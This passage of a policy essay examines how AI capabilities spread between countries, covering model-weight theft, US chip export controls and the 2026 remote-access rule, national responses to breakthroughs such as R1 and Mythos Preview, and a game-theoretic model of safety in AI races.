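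In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for such a brazen theft. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, reports that the sanctions affect five Chinese organisations.

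The case also shows how hard it is to protect secrets from an employee who needs them for work. Ding uploaded files for almost a year, and in December 2023, seven months after the last upload, he could still download them to his own computer. This evidence comes from one company several years ago, and the company's security may have improved since.

Outsiders know less about how well AI companies protect their weights today. In September 2026, Google's threat intelligence group reported that hackers increasingly target AI companies' models and source code, and it listed weights among the valuable targets, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. This is evidence of what attackers want, but not of how often they succeed. A successful theft might also stay hidden. If a government stole a frontier model and used it only on its own secret networks,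 public measures of the lag between countries would not show it.

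## Restricting chips and computing power

A developer that has copied a rival's methods, or even stolen its weights, still needs chips to run the model and train the next one. Since October 2022, the United States has used this need to hold back Chinese AI through export controls, which are government rules that forbid selling goods, or access to them, to foreigners, or require a license to do so.

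### Why governments can control chips

When DeepSeek published how it had trained R1, developers everywhere could use the method immediately. Chips spread less easily because each one has to be manufactured and shipped, and training a large model takes thousands of them. A stolen model fits on a hard drive, whereas ten thousand H100s fill about 1,250 servers and draw some seven megawatts before cooling.

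Very few companies can supply advanced AI chips. Nvidia and other designers depend on specialised software, most of it American. TSMC, which manufactures chips for them in Taiwan, depends on circuit-printing machines from the Dutch company ASML, on American and Japanese tools, and on Japanese materials. The processor then goes into a package with fast memory, mostly from South Korea, and other companies build the packages into servers.

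The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could each block or badly delay the production of leading AI chips. Under its "foreign direct product rule", the United States also claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American software or tools, so a Taiwanese factory may need an American licence to supply a Chinese customer. Washington still prefers its partners to pass their own controls. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that the 2024 rules offered exemptions to countries that did so, such as Japan and the Netherlands.

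A ban on selling chips starts to hurt the buyer when its existing stock is no longer enough. A ban on selling chipmaking machines works more slowly, because it limits how many chips the buyer can make for itself years later. The United States has used both against China.

### From the 2022 controls to the H200

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the original controls on China on 7 October 2022, covering advanced chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that the controls applied to the whole country because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" gives its armed forces access to the best commercial AI, so sanctions on military buyers alone would achieve little.

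The 2022 rule had a loophole because its limit depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how manufacturers could sell a fast chip with slower links, or with links whose speed the buyer could change later. Regulators also underestimated how far developers could get by using weaker chips in bulk. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China.

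In October 2023, BIS replaced link speed with performance density, a chip's processing performance divided by its area. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop buyers from sending chips to China through third countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. In December 2024, further rules extended the controls to the fast memory that AI chips need. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* explains that these rules were meant to delay China's advanced AI and weaken its own chip industry.

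The Biden administration made its last attempt to restrict chips in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easy access for 18 favoured countries and quotas for many others. It also created an export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS formally withdrew the rule, including the control on weights, in November 2026.

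The administration then loosened the limits on China itself. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for such sales, but in January 2026 it began to review applications case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The Federal Register (2026) lists the conditions. A company may ship to China at most half as many chips of a given model as it ships for use in the United States. An outside laboratory must test each shipment, and the buyer must screen its own customers so that banned organisations don't use the chips remotely.

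By the end of May 2026, the US government had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to congressional committee figures reported in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). The total counts approvals rather than deliveries and is not broken down by model. The committee also learned that Nvidia had asked Alibaba and ByteDance to comment on the draft conditions and had passed their views to the government. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department changed anything as a result.

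### The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent computing power from chips that it was not allowed to buy. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that renting out computing power was a service and fell outside its rules because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. The speech-recognition company iFlyTek rented Nvidia's A100 chips soon after the 2022 controls, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*.

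Chinese companies' use of foreign cloud services and data centres grew. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance was a leading customer of several American cloud companies. He added that ByteDance and other Chinese companies accounted for much of the roughly three gigawatts of data-centre capacity that Malaysia had added in a few years. That was as much capacity as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, he said.

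The new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, closes most of this route. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know that the centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies more than a certain amount of computing power, whether directly or through a middleman. The same applies if the computing power goes to companies from other countries under an American arms embargo, or to foreign subsidiaries of any of these companies.

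BIS sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which it calculates for each chip roughly as follows:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it has a TPP of about 16,000:

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 chips

A developer with 750 H100s would need about eight days to repeat the reasoning stage of R1's training, but five months to repeat the training of V3, the model R1 started from. Training the 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP model from the earlier example would take about 15 months. Under this limit, a developer could therefore improve an existing model or train a modest one, but could hardly train a new flagship.

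A developer might try to avoid the limit by renting 700 chips in each of ten places. BIS anticipated this by adding up the chips in "linked" data centres, whose network connections let them share work as a single system. Unlinked centres are counted separately, but they are poorly suited to training one large model because the chips have to exchange results constantly. According to the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), the text doesn't make clear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together.

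The rule also covers chips already abroad. If an operator in Malaysia installed H100s for local customers and now wants to rent a thousand of them to a Chinese company, it must first get a licence. Operators that already provided such services have 90 days. According to Lin, BIS said in guidance on 1 December that some of them must have permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and that it would decide each request individually. AnJie Broad stresses that applying by that date isn't enough.

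The rules include two commercially important exceptions. Chinese companies may still rent chips used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose the next video in an app, if the required notice is filed. American companies can avoid a new licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil if the exporter reports the shipments every month. BIS regards these five countries as likely places for chips to be diverted. It has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a less favourable export status, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

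The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round existing restrictions. The rule may be open to challenge in court. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it explicit power over remote access, and WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the new law. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS acted. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government.

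The rule on renting chips abroad is also somewhat inconsistent with the H200 policy. A Chinese company now needs American permission to rent more than about 750 H100s in Malaysia, yet the US government has approved the shipment of hundreds of thousands of chips to Chinese companies. One possible justification is that licensed sales come with conditions, while rentals did not. But American officials are much less able to check how a chip is used once it is in China.

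### What the controls have done so far

**Smuggling.** No one outside the smuggling networks knows how many chips have reached China illegally. The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. American authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it smuggled some of them to China and have not published a conclusion. Khaleej Times cites a Reuters report that a Chinese university with close ties to the army bought H200s in October 2026 although it was on an American blacklist. Such cases show that chips get past the controls, but they are little help in estimating the total. A few hundred smuggled chips would help a weapons laboratory much more than a company training a frontier model.

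**Rented chips.** The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access to chips a "path of least resistance" for companies that can't import them. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Lin, says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, while other developers combine Nvidia and Chinese hardware at home.

Moonshot is the best-documented case, although the details come from unnamed sources in a Reuters report published in The Business Times. One source said Moonshot prefers overseas providers for training and could not replace them with the capacity available in China. If it lost all overseas access, the company would expect the gap between major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more, and Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Another source said Moonshot was looking for more computing power in Europe.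 The rule applies worldwide, so Moonshot would still have to stay below the limit or find an operator willing to break the rule.

The effect on the lag is smaller than a doubling. Kimi K3 was at least 4.4 months behind the American frontier at launch, and the lag grows until the next release:

average lag = lag at launch + half the time between releases

The average is about 7.4 months with a release every six months and 10.4 months with a release every 12. This calculation assumes that each new Kimi is as close to the frontier at launch as K3 was, which is optimistic for a company with fewer chips. But it leaves out smaller updates and other Chinese developers, either of which could shorten the wait.

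Z.ai faces a similar problem, again according to an unnamed source. It had hoped to finish and release GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026, but the new rule could delay the launch to the first quarter of 2027 or later. These are forecasts from the first weeks of the rule, and a company that wants licences has a reason to describe the harm as severe. The rule has already affected suppliers. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a Financial Times report cited by Reuters.

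In September 2023, Huawei launched a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. American controls were meant to keep Chinese factories from making logic chips at 16 nanometres or below. (The numbers name generations of chip technology, and smaller ones are more advanced.) CSIS considers the phone the most dramatic sign that Washington had underestimated China's ability to get round technical limits.

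A phone processor is much smaller than an AI chip, though, and making chips in large numbers has been the greater difficulty. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Even if Huawei's output doubled relative to Nvidia's every year, it would take more than three and a half years to reach half of Nvidia's. Triolo says that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training.

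Long training runs are a separate problem because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, and a fault in one can interrupt the rest. Meituan showed with LongCat 2.0 that a large model can be trained entirely on Chinese chips, and Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on systems built around its Ascend processors. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether such systems can sustain long runs at a level close to that of the leading Western developers. The United States has also tried to limit Huawei's market abroad. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips risked breaking its rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

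### Whether the controls work

Supporters argue that the controls lengthen the lag, but only after a delay. Chinese companies had stocks of older chips in 2022, could buy the H800 for another year and could rent computing power abroad until last month. A good Chinese model in 2025 therefore doesn't show that chips don't matter. Supporters expect the effect to grow as American developers expand their computing power and Chinese developers can't.

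The waiting formula for smaller budgets roughly shows how this would happen. Suppose a Chinese developer starts with a tenth of the leader's compute, the leader's compute grows fivefold a year, and better methods cut the compute needed to repeat a given model to a sixth each year. The table shows how long the Chinese developer would need to match the leader's best model, depending on how fast its own compute grows.

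| Yearly growth of the follower's compute | Leader's model of today | Leader's model in one year | Leader's model in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| Twofold | 11 months | 16 months | 20 months |
| None | 15 months | 26 months | 37 months |

A follower whose computing power grows as fast as the leader's stays eight months behind. If controls limit that growth to a doubling each year, the follower falls further behind with each new generation, although at first the controls add only three months to the gap. These figures leave out distillation and would change if methods improved at a different rate, but the main effect of the controls would still come after a delay.

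The controls should hurt mass deployment even more than training. Processing a token with a finished model takes about a third as many operations as training on it. But if 100 million office workers each had a model the size of R1 read and write a million tokens a day, this would take more than 200,000 H100s running day and night at 40% of their peak speed. That much use per worker is plausible if the model works through files and software on its own. A country could therefore train an excellent model on ten thousand chips but be unable to deploy it on that scale.

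Critics think the controls push Chinese developers towards methods and suppliers that the United States can't restrict. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to companies short of computing power because one expensive question to an American model yields an answer they can use repeatedly. Shanghai and Shenzhen encourage techniques that need less compute. Z.ai claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights, perform as well as models three or four times its size. Moonshot, which has preferred to use Nvidia chips abroad, now plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training models on their chips, according to an unnamed source.

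Efficiency gains alone are a weak argument against the controls, because American developers can also use better methods, including those Chinese companies publish, and they have more chips to run them on. The effect on Chinese chipmakers is a more serious objection, because a ban gives Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and their money and bug reports help it improve. Rhodium Group's *All In* identified this risk in the 2023 rules and described them as a bet that time was on America's side while China tried to replace American technology faster.

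The restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory are meant to win that bet. Even if Huawei had every customer in China, it couldn't supply them all unless SMIC could make enough chips. The disagreement is over whether Chinese factories can expand without foreign tools before the chip shortage sets Chinese developers back several generations of models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Lin quotes, expects the gap with the best American models to widen in the near term, but he also expects China to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

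The Institute for Security and Technology points out that H200 sales give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have, which helps it develop better models. A supporter of the sales could answer that each H200 also takes an order away from Huawei. If Chinese companies keep shifting to Huawei even when they can buy H200s, current restrictions can't be the main reason for the shift, though their experience of earlier ones might be.

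Chan proposes judging whether the chip controls still work by how well Chinese models perform when developers train them entirely on Chinese chips. LongCat has already shown that such training can work, so the test is how close these models come to the frontier and how many companies can afford to build them. If several Chinese flagship models of late 2027 use only Chinese hardware from the start of training and arrive about five months behind the best American model, as Kimi K3 did, the controls will have lost most of their effect. If those models are a year or more behind while Chinese developers with Nvidia chips stay close, the shortage of good chips is still holding China back.

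Comparing Chinese developers with one another is better for this purpose than comparing them with American ones, because safeguards against distillation or a pause at an American company would affect the gap between the countries whatever chips the Chinese developers used. The comparison also requires companies to say honestly which chips they trained on, but a developer that used smuggled or secretly rented Nvidia chips has good reason to credit Huawei instead.

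## How other governments and companies respond to a breakthrough

A breakthrough can change what people in other countries do before any method, model or chip reaches them. Suppose a company is considering an unproven way of training models. The work would cost $100 million and bring in $300 million if it succeeded, and the company's engineers think it has a 25% chance of success.

expected gain = chance of success × value of success − cost

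The expected gain is −$25 million, so the company doesn't start. Then a foreign rival demonstrates a model trained in roughly this way. From that news alone, the engineers raise their estimate of the chance of success to 80%, and the expected gain becomes $140 million. The estimate stays below 100% because they could still fail where the rival succeeded.

Before GPT-3, Google and DeepMind were able to build such a model but were unsure of its value. OpenAI's announcement of o1 gave its rivals more information, by showing that reinforcement learning was worth the money.

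A demonstration also helps anyone asking for money, such as a minister or a founder, because they can point to something a rival has built. This makes its effect hard to measure, since people use famous events to justify plans they already had, so it helps to check what was already under way before the event.

### AlphaGo and China's plan of July 2017

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go, a board game long thought too hard for computers. Asia Society reports that more than 280 million people in China watched, and compares the excitement that followed with the American reaction to Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite. In May 2017, AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie of China, then the best human player. On 20 July, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published *A Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*,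 whose goal was to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030.

There is little direct evidence that the Go matches influenced the plan. Quartz cites a New York Times report in which two unnamed professors who had advised the government said the defeats played a role. The investor Kai-Fu Lee stresses in his book *AI Superpowers* that the plan came less than two months after Ke Jie's last game, but such a short gap is a reason to doubt that this match started it. The plan covers almost every field from health care to defence, and many ministries had to agree on it, so officials had probably been working on it well before May.

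The 2016 match is a more plausible cause because it left 16 months for drafting. In February 2017, between the two matches, China's economic planning agency said it would fund a deep-learning laboratory run by the search company Baidu. Quartz considers the laboratory a copy of DeepMind.

China's AI plan also had causes unrelated to Go. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a product of ordinary central planning. Creemers considered it "not a moonshot" because it listed many objectives but gave little detail on how to reach them. Triolo and Webster think the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence, used AI to stay relevant. The plan linked AI to almost all of the ministry's other programmes and gave the ministry a new office. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) points out that Chinese technology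 companies had also invested heavily in AI long before the state set any targets.

AlphaGo's matches probably made AI a higher priority for the Chinese government and made the spending easier to defend, but they don't seem to have shown it which method to fund. The government's AI plan backed self-adaptive learning, but also swarm intelligence, brain-inspired AI and quantum-accelerated machine learning.

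It is just as hard to tell how much private investment the plan caused. Lee writes that Chinese investors responded to the plan and provided 48% of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017, passing Americans for the first time. But the plan came out more than halfway through the year, so if that figure covers all of 2017, it probably includes investments made before the plan.

### R1 and the American reaction

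DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. American companies already knew that reasoning models worked, because OpenAI had built the first one. They learned from R1 that a Chinese company could match it within months, apparently at low cost.

Investors reacted late to DeepSeek's training costs. DeepSeek had published the cost of V3's final training run in December 2024, but Nvidia's shares didn't crash until 27 January 2025, after R1 had made DeepSeek famous and far more people had heard of the figure. Investors who sold were betting that developers would need fewer chips, which was a poor guess. By July 2025 Nvidia was worth more than $4 trillion, a record for any company.

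Several American decisions in January 2025 were not responses to DeepSeek, despite their timing. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, with plans to invest $500 billion, on 21 January. That was one day after R1's release, far too soon to have planned a venture of that size in response. Microsoft had said in early January that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year. President Trump ordered a national AI action plan on 23 January, before the market fell. The Biden administration had also issued its AI Diffusion Rule before R1's release.

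R1's effect is clearer in the companies' products. After its release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring some releases forward, although it had already previewed its o3 reasoning model in December and would have released the smaller o3-mini at about that time anyway. On 31 January he also said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. That August the company released gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. R1 can't be the only reason for the move to open weights, but the move came after R1 and went against several years of company policy.

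R1 changed what officials in Washington said more than what they did. Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry, but over the following year his administration loosened the chip controls. It stopped sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, in April 2025, but let them resume that summer and later allowed sales of the much better H200.

### South Korea after Mythos Preview

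In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and write working attacks that exploited them. Anthropic let only selected organisations use it, and most foreign governments had neither the model nor a description of how to build it.

South Korea already had a national programme, a contest between developers that started in June 2025 and aimed to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The two finalists were to get 1,000 chips each throughout 2027. In autumn 2026, the government announced a second, much larger project (The Korea Times, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The government will invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) as a shareholder,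 probably in a joint company of the country's best developers, and private partners must match the sum. The plan includes 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips.

Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that the government and Korean companies both thought competition had entered a completely different phase since Mythos Preview. The ambition to have a national model therefore predated the breakthrough, while the size of the new project and the decision to pool resources came after it. A ministry that wants more money has a reason to cite the most alarming event available, but the extra funding is real. The ministry's September budget proposal increased its AI spending by 84.3%, iNews24 reported (Seo, 2026). Parliament passed the budget on 2 December. The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026) doesn't mention the frontier project by name, but lists 4.6 trillion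 won for chips, data and talent, close to the amount proposed for them in September.

A second cause was the American government's decision in June 2026 to prohibit foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by suspending both models worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. Many countries concluded that Washington could cut them off again, according to an article from The Register reposted by SoylentNews. South Korea decided to train its own security model and hoped to have it by the end of the year. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon wants a national frontier model so that Korea does not become subordinate to other nations, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry to inject $3.5 bil. to develop frontier AI model* (2026). Mythos Preview's demonstration of what such a model could do came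 so close to the suspension that nobody can say how much of the budget each explains.

Japan's first response to the same model was defensive. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called finding the flaws in Japanese systems a "race against time", Jiji Press reported in *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"* (2026). In July her cabinet revised the national AI plan to protect banks, power and telecommunications, and moved away from corporate self-regulation. According to the Korean newspaper Asia Today, Mythos Preview directly triggered the revision. Japan also plans to put up to one trillion yen ($6.1 billion) over five years into a national model, but Khaleej Times' *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots by 2040* (2026) links that project to robots and to dependence on the United States and China, not to Mythos.

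### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

When a breakthrough draws in more competitors, each of them may take less care in order to be first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of this danger. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and the model has five variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which is how well it would do in the race if it took no precautions. Each team draws its own at random, with every value from 0 to µ equally likely.
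- µ is the highest possible capability. When µ is large, skill decides the race; when it is small, cutting safety does.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 to 1. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so each team's score is:

score = c − s

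The team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team gets 1 if it wins with an AI that works, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given the others' choices, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

In a hypothetical race between two teams that know everything about each other, A has a capability of 1.6, B has 1.2, and enmity is 1, so each team gets nothing if the other wins. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the higher score wins. If A chooses a safety of 0.7, it scores 0.9, and B can beat that with a safety just below 0.3. B prefers a nearly 30% chance of success to nothing, so it competes, and A has to cut its safety. At a safety of 0.4, A scores 1.2, which B could match only by taking no precautions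 and causing a certain disaster. B therefore gives up, and A wins with a 60% chance of disaster.

The general rule follows from B's choice. Call A's lead in capability Δ. To match A's score, B must accept a safety of s − Δ, so winning is worth s − Δ to B, while letting A win is worth s(1 − e). The two are equal when:

s = Δ / e

When rivals are fully hostile to each other, the leader can slow down for safety by exactly the size of its lead. Amodei likewise argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China.

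Armstrong and colleagues show that when each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability x chooses s = x / (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. For A that is 1.6 / 2 = 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster instead of 60%. If the teams don't know their own capability either, each sees an equal chance of winning and chooses s = µ / (en), again up to 1. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows the average chance of disaster with two teams.

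| Enmity (e) | Highest capability (µ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Information is dangerous here because a team can use it to judge when taking a risk would help it win. A team without information can't tell whether a small cut in safety would decide the race, and if it made the cut, it would bear the extra risk even when it would have won anyway. A leader that can see its rival's position knows it must cut safety if the rival is close behind, but it can be completely safe if the rival is far behind. This is why full information is sometimes less dangerous than partial information, as in the fourth row. But at µ = 2, two teams are less than one unit apart three times out of four, so at full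 enmity the leader usually has to give up some safety.

Adding another competitor usually increases the risk. With e = 1 and µ = 2, a third team raises the three risks from 0% to 33%, from 33% to 50%, and from 42% to 53%. In the model, a breakthrough that leads one more country to enter the race therefore usually adds danger, even if that country never wins.

### Where real races differ

Real developers sell what they build along the way instead of racing to one finish and then stopping. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) therefore models a race of many rounds. In each round, two teams choose to be safe or unsafe and split a fixed income in proportion to their speed. If the unsafe team is twice as fast, it gets two thirds of that round's income and the safe team gets one third. Each team can also respond to what its rival did in the previous round.

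Participants in a similar game responded this way in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). They took account of their opponent's previous choice, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This agrees with the middle case of Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a team that knows only its own capability takes fewer precautions the weaker it is. But players in an experiment have no voters, generals or safety staff to answer to, so I would not infer much about governments from the result beyond the direction of the effect.

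The claim about information has also been challenged. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for these firms to hold back. The 2013 result concerns a single race, where the leader uses knowledge of a rival mainly to decide how much risk to take, whereas firms that want to keep to a slower pace over time need to see that the other is doing the same. A government that hopes for mutual restraint therefore can't treat the 2013 result as a reason for secrecy.

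Armstrong and colleagues' model also leaves out the false beliefs that real officials can hold. Suppose A, with its lead of 0.4, wrongly believes that B is only 0.1 behind. A will choose a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster will rise from 60% to 90% although B is no stronger than before. If people in Washington have overestimated China since R1, as Qian suggests, such mistakes deserve more attention than they get in the model.

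Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) presents conflicting views of how the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) affects security. AGI is roughly a system that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people and with some independence. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which states can't tell what their rivals have, so a faster and more open race could be more stable. Brundage answers that speed makes companies cut corners, as they already do. Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true. The weak point in Kreps's argument is that it requires the race to be open as well as fast. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), however, argues that racing promotes secrecy and leaves less time for safety research.

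Talk of an AI race may also help start one. People who favour racing often describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject this description in *Against racing to AGI*. They think that racing is also very risky for the racer, that its benefits may be smaller than supporters expect, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. If they are right, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, but a speech about winning could be enough to convince one side that the other won't hold back.

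This is a form of the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure and lead them to respond. AI investment is especially prone to it because the same data centre can serve civilian or military purposes. Chinese officials who see American companies buying hundreds of thousands of chips can't tell from outside what the chips are for, and Americans looking at Huawei's factories have the same problem. Still, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument is not very reassuring if the other side would race anyway, so a good deal depends on what China wants.

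### Whether China has the same goal

OpenAI was founded to build AGI, and other leading American laboratories have similar aims. Chinese policy documents mostly emphasise practical uses of AI. Creemers wrote that the government's 2017 plan was mainly concerned with problems at home, such as the cost of health care in an ageing country, traffic and the conduct of civil servants, and that it would be a mistake to see the plan merely as a bid for world domination. The "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council issued in August 2025, sets targets for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

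However, Kania, another of Creemers's co-authors, read the same 2017 plan as a serious attempt to lead the world in the next generation of AI, with military uses among its aims. Some Chinese companies also share the American laboratories' goal of building AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that this was his company's aim. And China's government may emphasise the use of AI because its developers have too few chips to lead at the frontier. If so, its priorities could change once Huawei has caught up in chipmaking.

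The public evidence therefore fits a Chinese state that mainly wants to use AI widely and Chinese companies that want to build the most capable models. It doesn't fit well with a single national project racing towards AGI. Public documents can't rule out a secret programme, but one on the scale of the American laboratories would need so many chips that it would be hard to hide from China's AI companies, which are competing for the same supply.

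### When a lead discourages rivals

A rival's success can also discourage others from trying. The company in the opening example expected $300 million from success, but it will now come second. With an 80% chance of success and a cost of $100 million, the project is profitable on average only if second place is worth more than $125 million. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, once the leader's advantage is at least e, the follower is no longer a threat and the leader can be completely safe. A large lead is therefore good for safety in the model, as long as the follower accepts it.

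South Korea's plans show both reactions. Ryu said the government had to choose between a mid-tier model and one that could compete with the world's best, and that the developers in the older contest thought reaching the frontier would need a different approach. The older project will now focus on models for particular industries. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that users will want its models if the frontier project succeeds, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026). Even the frontier project may have modest aims. In September officials spoke of matching the global frontier, but by October the stated aim was to compete with the leading Chinese open models, which are months behind that frontier.

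Most countries can't afford even an effort the size of South Korea's, where the government alone is putting in about $3.5 billion. That is about 350 times the $10 million of compute that Cottier estimates a small team would have needed to copy GPT-3 in 2022. For a smaller country, the sensible response to a foreign breakthrough is usually to subscribe to the new model or to download an open-weight one a few months later.

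That choice depends on the supply continuing. A national copy that is six months out of date is worth little while a foreign company sells its best model to everyone at a low price, but it may be the best model available if that company's government cuts foreigners off. The American suspension of June 2026 was brief, but it gave governments that had been content to buy AI a reason to pay for their own.

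## What the spread does to military and cyber power

Two countries can get very different amounts of military power from the same AI model. Something similar happened with the aircraft carrier, which the British navy invented in 1918. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, recalls that the British were the best in the world with battleships, so they saw carriers mainly as a way to launch planes that spotted targets for the guns. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, used the carrier as a mobile airfield that could attack on its own, and this changed naval warfare.

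### Why some armed forces gain more than others

Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, explains such cases with his adoption capacity theory. How fast a military innovation spreads, and whom it helps, depends on how much money it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Aircraft carriers cost so much that only rich states buy them. An innovation requires more organisational change when it alters what a force regards as its main task, or threatens the status of its leading group, such as fighter pilots in an air force. The Soviet Union tried to master carrier operations for decades and failed. Expensive innovations therefore favour states that are already powerful, but innovations that require major organisational change can hurt those states, because a force that thinks it is winning sees little reason to change.

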